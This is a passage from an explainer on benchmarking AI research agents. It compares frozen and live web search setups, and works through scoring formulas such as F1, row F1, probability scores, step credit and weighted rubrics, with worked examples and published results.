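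| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% (10.4) | 35.4% (8.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% (10.0) | 36.8% (9.0) |
| Search-R1 32B | 0.5% | 3.9% (1.8) | 10.4% (1.7) |

All these models were more accurate with the better search engine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, than with BM25, and they needed slightly fewer searches. The accuracy of both Claude models more than doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth to eighth of the ten models tested, behind both Claude models and GPT-4.1. Even a completely frozen test therefore ranks agents only for the search engine it uses.

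The fixed collection also shows where agents fail. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when Chen and colleagues gave it all the supporting documents, but only 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25, so most of its errors came from failing to find the evidence. The search tool also limited accuracy by showing only about the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy with the better engine rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

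None of these figures can substitute for a score on the live web. With live Google search, GPT-5 reached 59.9%, which is between its two scores on the stored collection. A small collection assembled for a few hundred questions may make searching easier, and Chen and colleagues tested this in the August 2025 version of their paper by adding nearly 9.7 million general web pages. They describe the enlarged collection as about ten times larger, but by their own counts it is nearly 100 times larger. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Chen and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the size of the collection, but the better engine's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and the only other model they tested this way, Search-R1, also scored poorly.

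A tester can also keep the model fixed and change the search provider on the live web. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, did this in August 2026 with four models and four search providers. It used WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which agents fill in tables of facts. GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns scored highest, with 84.0% on the benchmark's measure of correct items. These results are useful to someone choosing a provider now, but nobody can repeat the test exactly once the providers change their engines.

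### When averages agree but tasks don't

In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) built a much larger stored web for agents that write reports. It includes about 87 million popular English pages from 2022 and more than 180 million from late 2024, and repeating a search returns results in the same order. They gave five systems 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, first with each system's usual commercial search and then with the 2022 pages. They mainly measured the share of key points that each report covered, taking those points from pages that people had clicked on when searching for the same thing.

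GPT-Researcher, an open-source report writer, covered 60.6% of the key points with commercial search and 64.7% with the stored pages. OpenDeepSearch covered 32.9% with commercial search and 42.8% with the stored pages. The key points were taken from the clicked pages, which came from the same 2022 crawl as the stored collection, so systems that searched this collection were more likely to find those pages. The higher scores therefore don't show that the stored collection has a better search engine.

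Only two of the five systems swapped places in the ranking, and they had been almost tied. Results for individual questions agreed much less, especially on whether the cited pages supported a report's claims. When a system found different pages, it often made different claims too. Many of these differences cancel out over 1,000 questions, but they cancel out less in a benchmark with 100 tasks.

*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a separate stored web for each of its 100 report-writing tasks. Each contains supporting pages, misleading pages that look relevant but are outdated, one-sided or wrong, and unhelpful pages on related topics. The researchers can vary the total length from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens while keeping all the supporting pages, which would be impossible on the live web. As the length rose from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's citation coverage (the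 share of necessary documents that its report cited) fell from 64.7% to 48.5%. In a separate test on 20 tasks, the models did better when the researchers removed the misleading pages.

Xie and colleagues also ran two models with live search on some of the English tasks. Qwen3-235B's average score changed only from 48.3 to 48.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 57.1 to 57.8. They conclude that the stored web is a reliable substitute and that citation coverage was particularly consistent. Coverage fell by only 1.4 points for Gemini, but by 8.3 for Qwen. Qwen's average hardly changed because other parts of its score rose, including instruction following, which gained 5.6 points.

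Qwen's citation coverage fell, but its research may not have been worse, because the measure counts only the documents that Xie and colleagues had marked as necessary. An agent on the live web can lose marks for citing a different page that contains the same fact. Live and frozen scores should therefore be compared separately for each measure, and ideally for each task.

### Training on simulated search

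Developers also use stored webs to train agents, and their results can look like evidence that frozen tests are accurate. On 1 December 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released DR Tulu 2, a small open research agent trained entirely on stored pages. Training requires an agent to attempt many tasks repeatedly, and one run can involve around 10 million searches, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. In Ai2's comparison, search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 with stored pages.

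In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues (2026) had an agent write questions about a collection of documents. They then predicted the queries an agent would make while answering, and fetched and stored the resulting web pages once. In tests on the live web, average accuracy was 27.5% for the untrained model, 35.4% for one trained with live search and 38.2% for one trained on the stored pages, so they found no loss from training on stored pages.

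Earlier results were mixed. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports that a model trained with live Google search outscored an otherwise identical one trained on a local copy of Wikipedia by 1.88 percentage points. In *SearchGym* (2026), an agent trained offline beat a web-trained one by 17 points on xbench-DeepSearch, but the web-trained agent was a separate system, so the difference may have had other causes.

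DR Tulu 2 shows that agents can learn useful skills by training on stored pages, but those skills were tested on the live web. The result therefore doesn't show that a test on stored pages measures the same thing as a live test. Its accuracy depends on whether the agents that do best on stored pages also do best on live ones.

A simulation's differences from the real web may even make it better for training agents. Chen, Faria and colleagues found that agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and did better on the live web afterwards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a simulator whose snippets deliberately leave out details. Agents trained in it went from 2.5 to 4.0 page-reading calls per run, while agents trained with live search went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agents scored slightly higher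 on WideSearch.

If a frozen copy of the web returned uninformative search snippets, an agent that rarely opened pages would do badly, even though that habit works well with real search results. To find out whether a frozen test ranks agents correctly, researchers have to run many agents on the same tasks in both settings, several times each. The comparison of eleven agents by Bosse and colleagues comes closest, but its two runs per task are too few to settle small differences.

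### What a stored copy leaves out

The most obvious problem with a stored copy is missing pages. If the crawl missed the page with the answer, every agent that relies on the copy will fail, and repeated runs won't reveal the problem because they will fail in the same way. Better agents' scores may be affected more, since these agents may look in places the designers did not expect. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that RetroSearch could prevent them from seeing a new and better way of solving a task.

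A stored copy can also make a task too easy by leaving out pages that would mislead an agent. Designers know the right answer and can make sure the copy includes the pages needed to find it, but as Bosse and colleagues note, predicting the many ways an agent could go wrong is much harder. On the live web, an agent looking for the number of device recalls might find an outdated total on a popular site and stop there. If the crawl missed that site, the agent can't make this mistake. The broad crawl behind RetroSearch and the misleading pages in *BrowseComp-Plus* and *DR3-Eval* reduce the problem, but they only cover mistakes that turn up in the designers' own searches.

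Stored pages also always load, so a test that uses them doesn't measure how well an agent copes when a page is unavailable. On the live web, some sites are blocked and some pages are temporarily down, and a good agent looks for the same information elsewhere. RetroSearch also doesn't let agents click through a site, so an agent that can operate an online database gets no credit for it.

Blocking still affects which pages get into the stored copy. Most news sites block Common Crawl, so it is a poor backup for questions about current events. Chen and colleagues discarded 137 BrowseComp questions because they could not download at least one page cited as evidence, and another 124 because o3 had supplied no evidence. The remaining questions may therefore favour sources that are easy to download and that an OpenAI model tends to find.

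Finally, a model may have been trained on material published after the pages were stored. If the pages date from early 2025, the training data of a 2026 model may include later reports that contain the answer, which would raise its score even if its research is no better. Newer training data could also lower the score, for example if the model gives a newer figure than the one in the answer key. Testing each model without tools helps to detect the first problem. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its training data included BrowseComp. Bosse and colleagues expect to need new snapshots periodically and to rerun the whole benchmark, so scores from different snapshots won't be directly comparable.

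### Fetching the sources again

A tester can also let agents use the live web and then check their answers against the pages they cite. This suits questions whose answers keep changing, such as the current prices of language models, because the tester doesn't need a stored answer. Ning and colleagues do this in three steps. A language model extracts the factual claims from a report, along with the address cited for each. A program fetches those pages. A model grader then gives each cited claim a score $s_i$ of 1 if the page fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The average over the cited claims is the report's citation precision:

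$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{cited}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{cited}}} s_i.$$

If a report has 30 cited claims, and the cited pages fully support 20, partly support 6 and don't support 4, its precision is $(20 + 3)/30 \approx 0.77$, with partial support counted as half. A second measure, citation recall, is the share of all claims that have a citation. It prevents an agent from getting a high score by citing only its safest claims.

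This method checks whether an answer matches its sources, but not whether the sources are right. An agent that copies a false number from an anonymous blog and cites the blog will pass. An agent that lists only three of ten satellites will also pass if it cites a good source for each. Evaluators still need some form of answer key to catch such errors and omissions.

The citation check also depends on which pages the checking program can open. With their own search, a Perplexity system and an OpenAI system had citation precision of 55.7% and 57.7%, compared with 89.1% for GPT-Researcher. When Ning and colleagues read some of the commercial reports, they found that some citations supported a whole section rather than a specific claim, but also that their program could not fully download some cited pages. The checker may therefore account for part of the gap. A page may also change between the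 agent's visit and the check, which can make a correct claim look false. The tester can avoid this by saving each page when the agent opens it.

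## Scoring facts, lists, probabilities and completed steps

If a task has an answer key, a tester can score an agent's output with a simple formula. The choice of formula determines how much an agent gains by guessing and how much it loses by missing one item. Different formulas can give the same answers quite different scores, and sometimes rank agents differently.

### Right or wrong

The simplest method gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that answers 11 of 18 questions correctly has an average score of $11/18 \approx 0.61$.

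A test may require more than the right figure. On Find Number tasks, *Deep Research Bench* gives an agent the point only if the number is correct, an excerpt from a web page supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one in the answer key. An agent that takes the right number of device recalls from an anonymous blog would therefore get 0, the same as an agent with the wrong number. The rules are looser for some Derive Number tasks, which accept any figure within a reasonable range, and for Find Original Source, which accepts any web address on a list.

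Near misses score zero under this method. Bosse and colleagues try to compensate by using more tasks, but some of their categories are small. Each agent attempts the ten Derive Number tasks twice, so one extra correct answer raises its category average by 0.05.

### Lists and padding

Many research tasks ask for several items, and an agent can go wrong by missing some or by including others that don't belong. Two measures capture these errors separately. *Precision* is the share of the agent's items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the items in the key that the agent found. If the agent submits $S$ items, the key contains $G$, and $C$ items are in both, then

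$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{G}.$$

The usual way to combine them is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2C}{S + G}.$$

Suppose the answer key for the task about satellites and accidental collisions contains ten satellites. A careful agent lists eight, six of them correctly. Another agent lists every satellite it has seen mentioned near the word "collision".

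| Satellites listed | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The longer list scores much higher on recall, although a reader would have to check 60 satellites to find the nine correct ones. An extra item can never lower recall, so scoring on recall alone rewards an agent for listing everything it can generate. F1 penalizes this because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average of 0.15 precision and 0.90 recall is 0.53, about twice the F1 score.

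Guessing can still pay under F1. If an agent adds one more item that has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score changes from $2C/(S+G)$ to $2(C+p)/(S+G+1)$. This is an improvement whenever

$$p > \frac{C}{S+G} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The careful agent has an F1 score of 0.67, so adding any satellite with more than a one-in-three chance of being right raises its score on average. For an agent with a score of 0.2, the threshold is one in ten. F1 therefore discourages indiscriminate padding, but it also rewards including some items that are more likely to be wrong than right.

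Real agents do pad their lists. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that experts cited on a topic. In the main test, OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, 20.92%, and an F1 score of 24.41%. Three newer agents reached a recall of up to 25.14% in a later test, but mainly by listing more papers, so none had an F1 score above 19.74%. The later test also described the topics differently, which may account for part of the change.

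Despite this weakness, *Deep Research Bench* uses recall for all its Find Dataset and Gather Evidence tasks, because the key may be incomplete. A good item that the researchers overlooked counts as an error under precision but does not affect recall. Bosse and colleagues usually cap the length of the list, and they limit the key to items that any reasonable answer of that length should include. For a question about a company's current projects, an agent might be allowed 15 items, and the key might contain only the three most prominent projects.

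If the company has 40 projects that anyone can find online, an agent with no cap could list them all and get full marks. With a cap of 15, an agent that picks projects at random has a 15-in-40 chance of including each of the three, so its expected recall is 0.375. To do better, it has to judge which projects matter.

Padding a list still doesn't lower the score below the cap, though. An agent that names the three main projects and twelve trivial ones gets the same score as one that names only the three. The answer key also depends on the researchers' judgement of which projects are most prominent. Where people can compile a complete list, as for some Compile Dataset and Populate Reference Class tasks, Bosse and colleagues use F1 instead.

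### Near misses and complete answers

F1 gives credit for an incomplete list, but some users need the whole list. A company that asks for every regulation affecting a product may get little use from 90% of them. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Google, is built around this kind of request. It has 900 questions in 17 fields, most of which fix a date or a source so that the answer won't change. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the answer key, and the designers removed questions that turned out to be ambiguous.

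Alongside the average F1 score, Gupta and colleagues put each response into one of four categories:

- **Fully correct:** every item in the key and nothing else.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** every item in the key, plus at least one wrong item.
- **Partially correct:** some of the items in the key but not all.
- **Fully incorrect:** none of the items in the key.

An agent asked which US states border Maine might answer "New Hampshire and Vermont". Only New Hampshire does, so the response is correct with an extraneous answer. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.67. The designers call this hedging and give it no credit when a question asks for a single answer. An agent that names "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup gets 0, although its F1 score would also be 0.67.

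The table shows the four agents with the most fully correct responses in January 2026.

| Agent | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |

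The best agent had an F1 score of 82% but got only two lists in three completely right. An agent that finds nine of ten items and adds no wrong ones has an F1 score of $18/19 \approx 0.95$, but its list doesn't count as completely right. If an agent gets each item right with an independent probability of 0.95, it gets only about 60% of ten-item lists completely right.

The stricter measure also reverses the order of the last two agents. GPT-5 completed more lists than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro had the higher F1 score because fewer of its responses were fully incorrect. GPT-5's lead of 2.9 points on complete lists could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3.2 points. The seven-point difference in fully incorrect responses is much less likely to be due to chance. A user who will check and extend the list might therefore prefer Gemini 3 Pro, even if GPT-5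 does complete slightly more lists.

Scores have risen a lot since then. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 93.1% in June 2026. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* leaderboard gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 an F1 score of 95.0% in July. The best configuration in an August test by OpenRouter, which combined the newer Claude Opus 5 with a search service called Parallel, reached 77.0%, but OpenRouter reports accuracy rather than F1. If accuracy here means the share of complete lists, 77% could correspond to an F1 score of around 90%, because the two measures differed by 14 and 16 points for January's two leading agents. A reader who compares the three figures without checking the formula could conclude that Claude had become worse.

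### Correct cells and correct rows

Tables can be scored even more strictly. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on specialised data sites, where the necessary records appear only after the user sets the right filters. In one task, the agent must search a reptile database for snakes that the zoologist Boulenger described in India in 1890, then look up the current name and type specimen of each. Each of the 100 tasks requires a table with fixed columns, and the tables in the answer key have 2 to 44 rows.

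Li and colleagues calculate F1 for single cells (item F1) and for whole rows (row F1):

$$\text{item } F_1 = \frac{2C_{\text{item}}}{N_{\text{key}} + N_{\text{agent}}}, \qquad \text{row } F_1 = \frac{2C_{\text{row}}}{R_{\text{key}} + R_{\text{agent}}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of cells and $R$ the number of rows in each table, $C_{\text{item}}$ is the number of correct cells, and $C_{\text{row}}$ is the number of rows in which every cell is correct.

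Suppose the key has four rows and three columns, twelve cells in all. One agent returns four rows but gets one cell wrong in each of three rows. It has nine correct cells, so its item F1 is $18/24 = 0.75$, but only one correct row, so its row F1 is $2/8 = 0.25$. Another agent leaves out one row and gets the other three right. It also has nine correct cells, but its item F1 is $18/21 \approx 0.86$ and its row F1 is $6/7 \approx 0.86$. Row F1 therefore depends heavily on whether the mistakes are spread out or confined to a few rows.

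Li and colleagues tested eleven systems, including some of the strongest models of spring 2026. Item F1 ranged from 14.87% to 66.18%, with a mean of 47.85%. Row F1, which scores complete rows, was much lower, ranging from 2.36% to 43.37% with a mean of 26.81%.

| System | Item F1 (rank) | Row F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2% (1) | 43.4% (1) |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.6% (2) | 33.3% (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.4% (3) | 38.5% (3) |
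| OpenAI Deep Research | 54.2% (6) | 41.5% (2) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.4% (7) | 33.7% (4) |
| Google Search AI Mode | 14.9% (11) | 2.4% (11) |

GLM-5.1 almost matched GPT-5.5 on item F1, which scores individual cells, and was far ahead of OpenAI Deep Research. But on row F1 it was ten points behind GPT-5.5 and eight behind OpenAI Deep Research. Row F1 is more useful to someone who plans to use a table without checking it and so needs complete rows, while item F1 is a better guide to how much work remains for someone who will check every cell anyway. Row F1 is also harsher on wide tables. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each cell right 90% of the time would complete 73% of rows with three columns but only 35% of rows with ten.

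The gap between item F1 and row F1 was widest when an agent found the right site but applied the wrong definition or time period. In 43 failed runs with this kind of error, item F1 averaged 52.5% and row F1 averaged 7.3%. For example, if the task is to find the number of complaints in each state in 2023 and the agent uses data for 2022, every row may have the right state and the wrong number, so half the cells would be correct but none of the rows would be.

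Tasks with tables of only one or two rows had the lowest scores, with an item F1 of 36.4% and a row F1 of 9.4%. Many of these tasks used data from the US census or a database of consumer complaints, where an agent has to get several filters right at once.

### Probabilities

On the Validate Claim tasks in *Deep Research Bench*, the agent returns a probability that a claim is true. Often nobody knows the truth, so Bosse and colleagues compare the agent's probability $a$ with the probability $h$ that human analysts gave after their own research:

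$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|a - h|}{\max(h,\, 1 - h)}.$$

The denominator is the largest possible distance from the analysts' answer, so scores range from 1 for an exact match to 0 for an answer as far away as possible.

Suppose the analysts think there is a 30% chance that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search. The largest possible distance from their estimate is 0.7. An agent that answers 50% scores $1 - 0.2/0.7 \approx 0.71$, an agent that answers 0% scores $1 - 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.57$, and an agent that answers 100% scores 0.

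This formula gives substantial credit to agents that don't commit to an answer. An agent that always answers 50% scores $0.5/\max(h, 1-h)$, so it gets at least 0.5 on every Validate Claim task without reading a single page. On a Find Number task, an agent that does no research will usually get 0. This is one more reason not to compare averages across task types. It also affects each model's overall score, which, according to Epoch AI, combines scoring methods that vary by task category.

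The penalty for the same error also varies. An answer 20 percentage points away from the analysts' is penalized 0.40 if they answered 50%, but only 0.22 if they answered 90%.

A more basic problem is that the analysts may be wrong. Suppose they give a claim a 30% probability, and an agent finds reliable measurements that they missed and answers 5%. That agent scores 0.64, while a less thorough agent that answers 40% scores 0.86, even if the claim is false. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman agent could lose points in this way, and they accept this in order to include claims whose truth is uncertain.

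If the truth eventually becomes known, a tester can avoid the problem by using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, so the more thorough agent would get the better score, $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ against the other agent's $0.40^2 = 0.16$.

### Credit for completed steps

All the scores so far depend only on the final output. If a task is so hard that most agents fail, these scores are close to zero and show little about how far each agent got. Mühlbacher and colleagues faced this problem in 2024 when they tested agents on eight tasks from their work for clients in finance and consulting, so they also gave credit for intermediate steps.

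The tasks varied widely in difficulty. The table gives the highest score that any agent achieved on each, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Highest score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from official data how many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year | 0.944 | o1-preview |
| Find forecasts that help predict whether bitcoin would trade above $90,000 before 2025 | 0.583 | o1-preview |
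| List the Chinese AI labs that have trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | 0.556 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Find original sources on relations between China and Russia since they announced a "friendship without limits" | 0.526 | o1-preview |
| Trace a blog's claim about paying users of ChatGPT's mobile app to its source | 0.438 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Work out how many research scientists OpenAI has | 0.333 | o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
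| Find how long after the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic the first study of antibodies in the population appeared | 0.208 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o |
| Estimate the number of paying ChatGPT users in June 2024 | 0.122 | o1-preview |

Besides o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the study included Llama 3.1 (the version with 405 billion parameters) and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini. As well as searching and reading pages, each model could run Python code, but none could click buttons or look at charts. The researchers combined the models with four scaffolds:

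- **ReAct:** the simple loop of thought, action and observation.
- **ReAct with sub-agents:** a lead agent whose only tool is to hand a task to a sub-agent, which has the full set of tools and reports back.
- **Planning:** an agent that keeps a written plan and revises it after every step.
- **Planning with sub-agents:** a lead agent that keeps a plan and hands each step to a sub-agent. It sees the plan and the reports, but not the individual searches.

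GPT-4o-mini could not handle sub-agents, so it ran on only two scaffolds. That left 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and each attempted every task once, for a total of 144 runs.

Mühlbacher and colleagues first solved the tasks themselves, or got as far as they could. They then wrote down the strategies that could work and the steps an ideal run would complete for each. This is feasible only if a task has few good strategies, so they chose tasks of that kind. For example, they left the Team subscription out of the question about ChatGPT users because there were too many ways to estimate it.

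The rubric for the Chinese AI labs is short. Labs often don't publish how much computing, measured in operations (FLOPs), went into training a model, but the research organisation Epoch AI maintains a dataset of estimates.

| Strategy | Step | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use Epoch AI's data | Page | Find the page with the dataset |
| | Download | Download the dataset |
| | Answer | Work out the correct answer from it |
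| Compile a list | Models | Put together a list of large models |
| | FLOPs | Find an estimate of the computing used for each |

Every step counts as a success, a partial success or a failure. If the agent never reaches a step because it failed an earlier one, that step earns nothing. A partial success is worth a third of a success, so the score for a strategy $S$ with $n$ steps is

$$\text{Score}_S = \frac{\text{successes} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{partial successes}}{n}.$$

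The end result also counts as 1, 1/3 or 0. The final score gives equal weight to the end result and to the strategy on which the agent did best:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_S \text{Score}_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \text{Score}_{\text{end}}.$$

Suppose the best strategy for a task has four steps, and an agent's marks are success, success, partial success and failure. Its step score is $(2 + 1/3)/4 \approx 0.583$. If its end result is a partial success, the final score is

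$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.583 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.333 \approx 0.458.$$

An agent that completes every step but never puts the results together gets 0.5, and an agent that makes no progress gets 0.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.556 on the Chinese labs task illustrates the formula. It used the scaffold that adds sub-agents to ReAct, and one sub-agent found Epoch AI's dataset almost immediately. But the lead agent had left the word "exhaustive" out of the sub-agent's instructions, so the sub-agent reported five recent models instead of all nine. The run succeeded on the page and download steps and partly succeeded on the answer step, for a step score of $2.333/3 \approx 0.778$. The end result was also a partial success, which brings the total to 0.556.

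### Which models and scaffolds did best

The next table gives average scores over all eight tasks for models from 2024, which far stronger models have since replaced.

| Scaffold | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.252 | 0.264 | 0.153 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| ReAct with sub-agents | 0.250 | 0.358 | 0.193 | 0.097 | – |
| Planning | 0.110 | 0.218 | 0.088 | 0.032 | 0.087 |
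| Planning with sub-agents | 0.290 | 0.198 | 0.206 | 0.126 | – |
| Average | 0.226 | 0.259 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.055 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, and o1-preview came second. Choosing the best scaffold for each task afterwards, which favours models with erratic results, puts o1-preview ahead by 0.406 to 0.385. That lead depends on one question, about Chinese incomes, on which o1-preview scored 0.944. Without it, Claude would lead by 0.345 to 0.329.

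Mühlbacher and colleagues conclude that ReAct with sub-agents was the best scaffold across models. It averaged 0.22 over the four larger models, compared with 0.21 for planning with sub-agents, 0.18 for plain ReAct and 0.11 for planning alone. But it ranks first only because of Claude. The other three models all did best with planning and sub-agents combined, and without Claude that scaffold would lead by 0.21 to 0.18. The evidence that sub-agents help at all is also modest. The researchers doubt that the result would replicate, and they note that some lead agents repeatedly handed the entire task to a sub-agent.

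The traces suggest why scaffolds mattered. Plain ReAct agents tended to ignore a promising dataset if its description looked less specific than other search results. Planning agents occasionally failed to update their plans and got stuck repeating the same action. GPT-4o accidentally deleted its notes halfway through the task on Chinese labs. Lead agents frequently left out context their sub-agents needed, such as when one asked for a distribution to be fitted to "quintile data" without naming the country. The more verbose o1-preview had less trouble with this, which may explain why it did well with the most complicated scaffold while Claude did not.

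### What step scores reward

Partial credit let researchers tell agents apart on tasks that almost none of them solved. It also made the scores depend on how the researchers expected an agent to proceed.

The task on Chinese labs shows how much one search can affect an agent's score. An agent that compiles part of a list by hand might partly succeed at both steps and the end result, scoring 0.333. If one of its searches happens to find Epoch AI's dataset, it can download the file, filter it and get full marks. That difference of 0.667 changes its average over eight tasks by 0.083, twice the gap between o1-preview's best scaffold and its third best. With only one run per task, nobody can tell whether the agent would usually have found the dataset.

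But some agents found the dataset by luck and still didn't use it to answer the question. With plain ReAct, GPT-4o came across the file while looking into one Chinese institute, decided not to use it, and named only that institute, which was wrong. With both scaffolds that had sub-agents, a GPT-4o sub-agent used the dataset to check a single company, but the lead agent didn't realise that the data could be used to answer the whole question. Separate marks for finding, downloading and using the data can show that an agent found the dataset but didn't make full use of it, which a score for the final answer alone can't show.

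Agents can also lose credit for a good approach that isn't on the list. If an agent finds all the right labs by a route that the researchers didn't foresee, it scores 0 for steps and 0.5 in total. An agent that completes every step of a listed strategy but never gives an answer also scores 0.5, even though it has produced nothing useful. In one run, an agent listed large models and estimated their training computation itself. The researchers thought its calculations looked good, though it had to make assumptions that often led to wrong numbers. In their notes, they placed this method outside the scope of the task, and the rubric has a step for finding estimates but none for making them.

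The rubric on China and Russia partly avoids this problem with a step for relevant findings not mentioned elsewhere. But that step is one of 13, so an agent's unforeseen findings can together add at most $1/26 \approx 0.04$ to its total.

Some of the weights are also arbitrary. A step is worth less when its strategy has more steps, so finding Epoch AI's page, one of three steps, adds 0.17 to the total, while compiling a list of models, one of two, adds 0.25. For agents that use the dataset, the correct answer counts both as a step and as the end result, so it is worth two-thirds of the total. If a partial success were worth half a success instead of a third, the example score of 0.458 would rise to 0.563.

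An agent may also score low for reasons outside its control. The researchers' ideal solution to the question about ChatGPT subscribers uses a figure from a chart in a recorded webcast, and agents without vision could not read that chart. Another run failed because the model provider's filter flagged a prompt as a possible usage-policy violation. Mühlbacher and colleagues advise readers to look at aggregate results rather than give too much weight to any single task, but one such failure can still noticeably change an average over eight runs.

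In 2025, *Deep Research Bench* replaced the step scores with scores for the final output and raised the number of tasks from eight to 89. Agents no longer lose marks for taking an unexpected route, but an agent that finds and downloads the right dataset and never gives an answer now scores zero.

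## Scoring reports against a rubric

After a grader marks a long report against each criterion in a rubric, a formula combines the marks into one score. The formula matters almost as much as the criteria, because it determines whether many small merits can make up for a serious omission.

### From marks to a score

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark mandatory criteria, without which a report is inadequate, and lower positive weights mark optional ones. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, such as factual errors or digressions, and cost points if the report has the fault. The grader decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and mark $m_i$, the score is

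$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}.$$

The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

Suppose a town council asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. An invented rubric for this task has six criteria, and one report gets the following marks.

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
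|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the cost of both kinds of bus over their whole lifetime | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Discusses how cold weather shortens the range | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses evidence from at least two towns that have switched | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Explains technical terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores emissions from generating the electricity | −3 | 1 | −3 |

The report earns 8.5 points out of a possible 16, so its score is $8.5/16 \approx 0.53$.

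Some benchmarks use only yes/no marking. If "partially" counts as "no", the report loses its 1.5 points for evidence from other towns, and its score falls to $7/16 \approx 0.44$. Yes/no marking can also raise a score, because it deducts nothing for a partial fault, while three-level marking deducts half the penalty.

Suppose a second report satisfies all the other positive criteria and has no faults, but never makes a recommendation. It scores $12/16 = 0.75$, higher than the first report, although it fails a mandatory criterion. In this formula, "mandatory" only means that a criterion has a large weight. Sharma and colleagues note that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish, so they also analyse failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately.

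### Where the agents of 2025 lost marks

For each *ResearchRubrics* task, one person wrote the prompt and rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or technology who worked on topics they knew, rather than specialists in each field.

They classified the 101 prompts on three axes of complexity:

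- **Conceptual breadth** is the number of separate topics or fields involved. A question about the environmental, economic and political factors behind renewable energy in Asia is broad.
- **Logical nesting** is the number of steps that depend on earlier ones. Developing an investment strategy, testing it against two historical scenarios and planning for contingencies takes at least four.
- **Exploration** is how much the prompt leaves unspecified. A question from someone who wants a new career with good prospects is high on this axis because it leaves at least three important factors open.

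Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% with three-level marks and 61.5% with yes/no marks, OpenAI Deep Research scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity Deep Research scored 56.6% and 48.7%. Scores fell as logical nesting increased and, less steeply, as breadth increased. Much stronger models have since replaced those behind these products.

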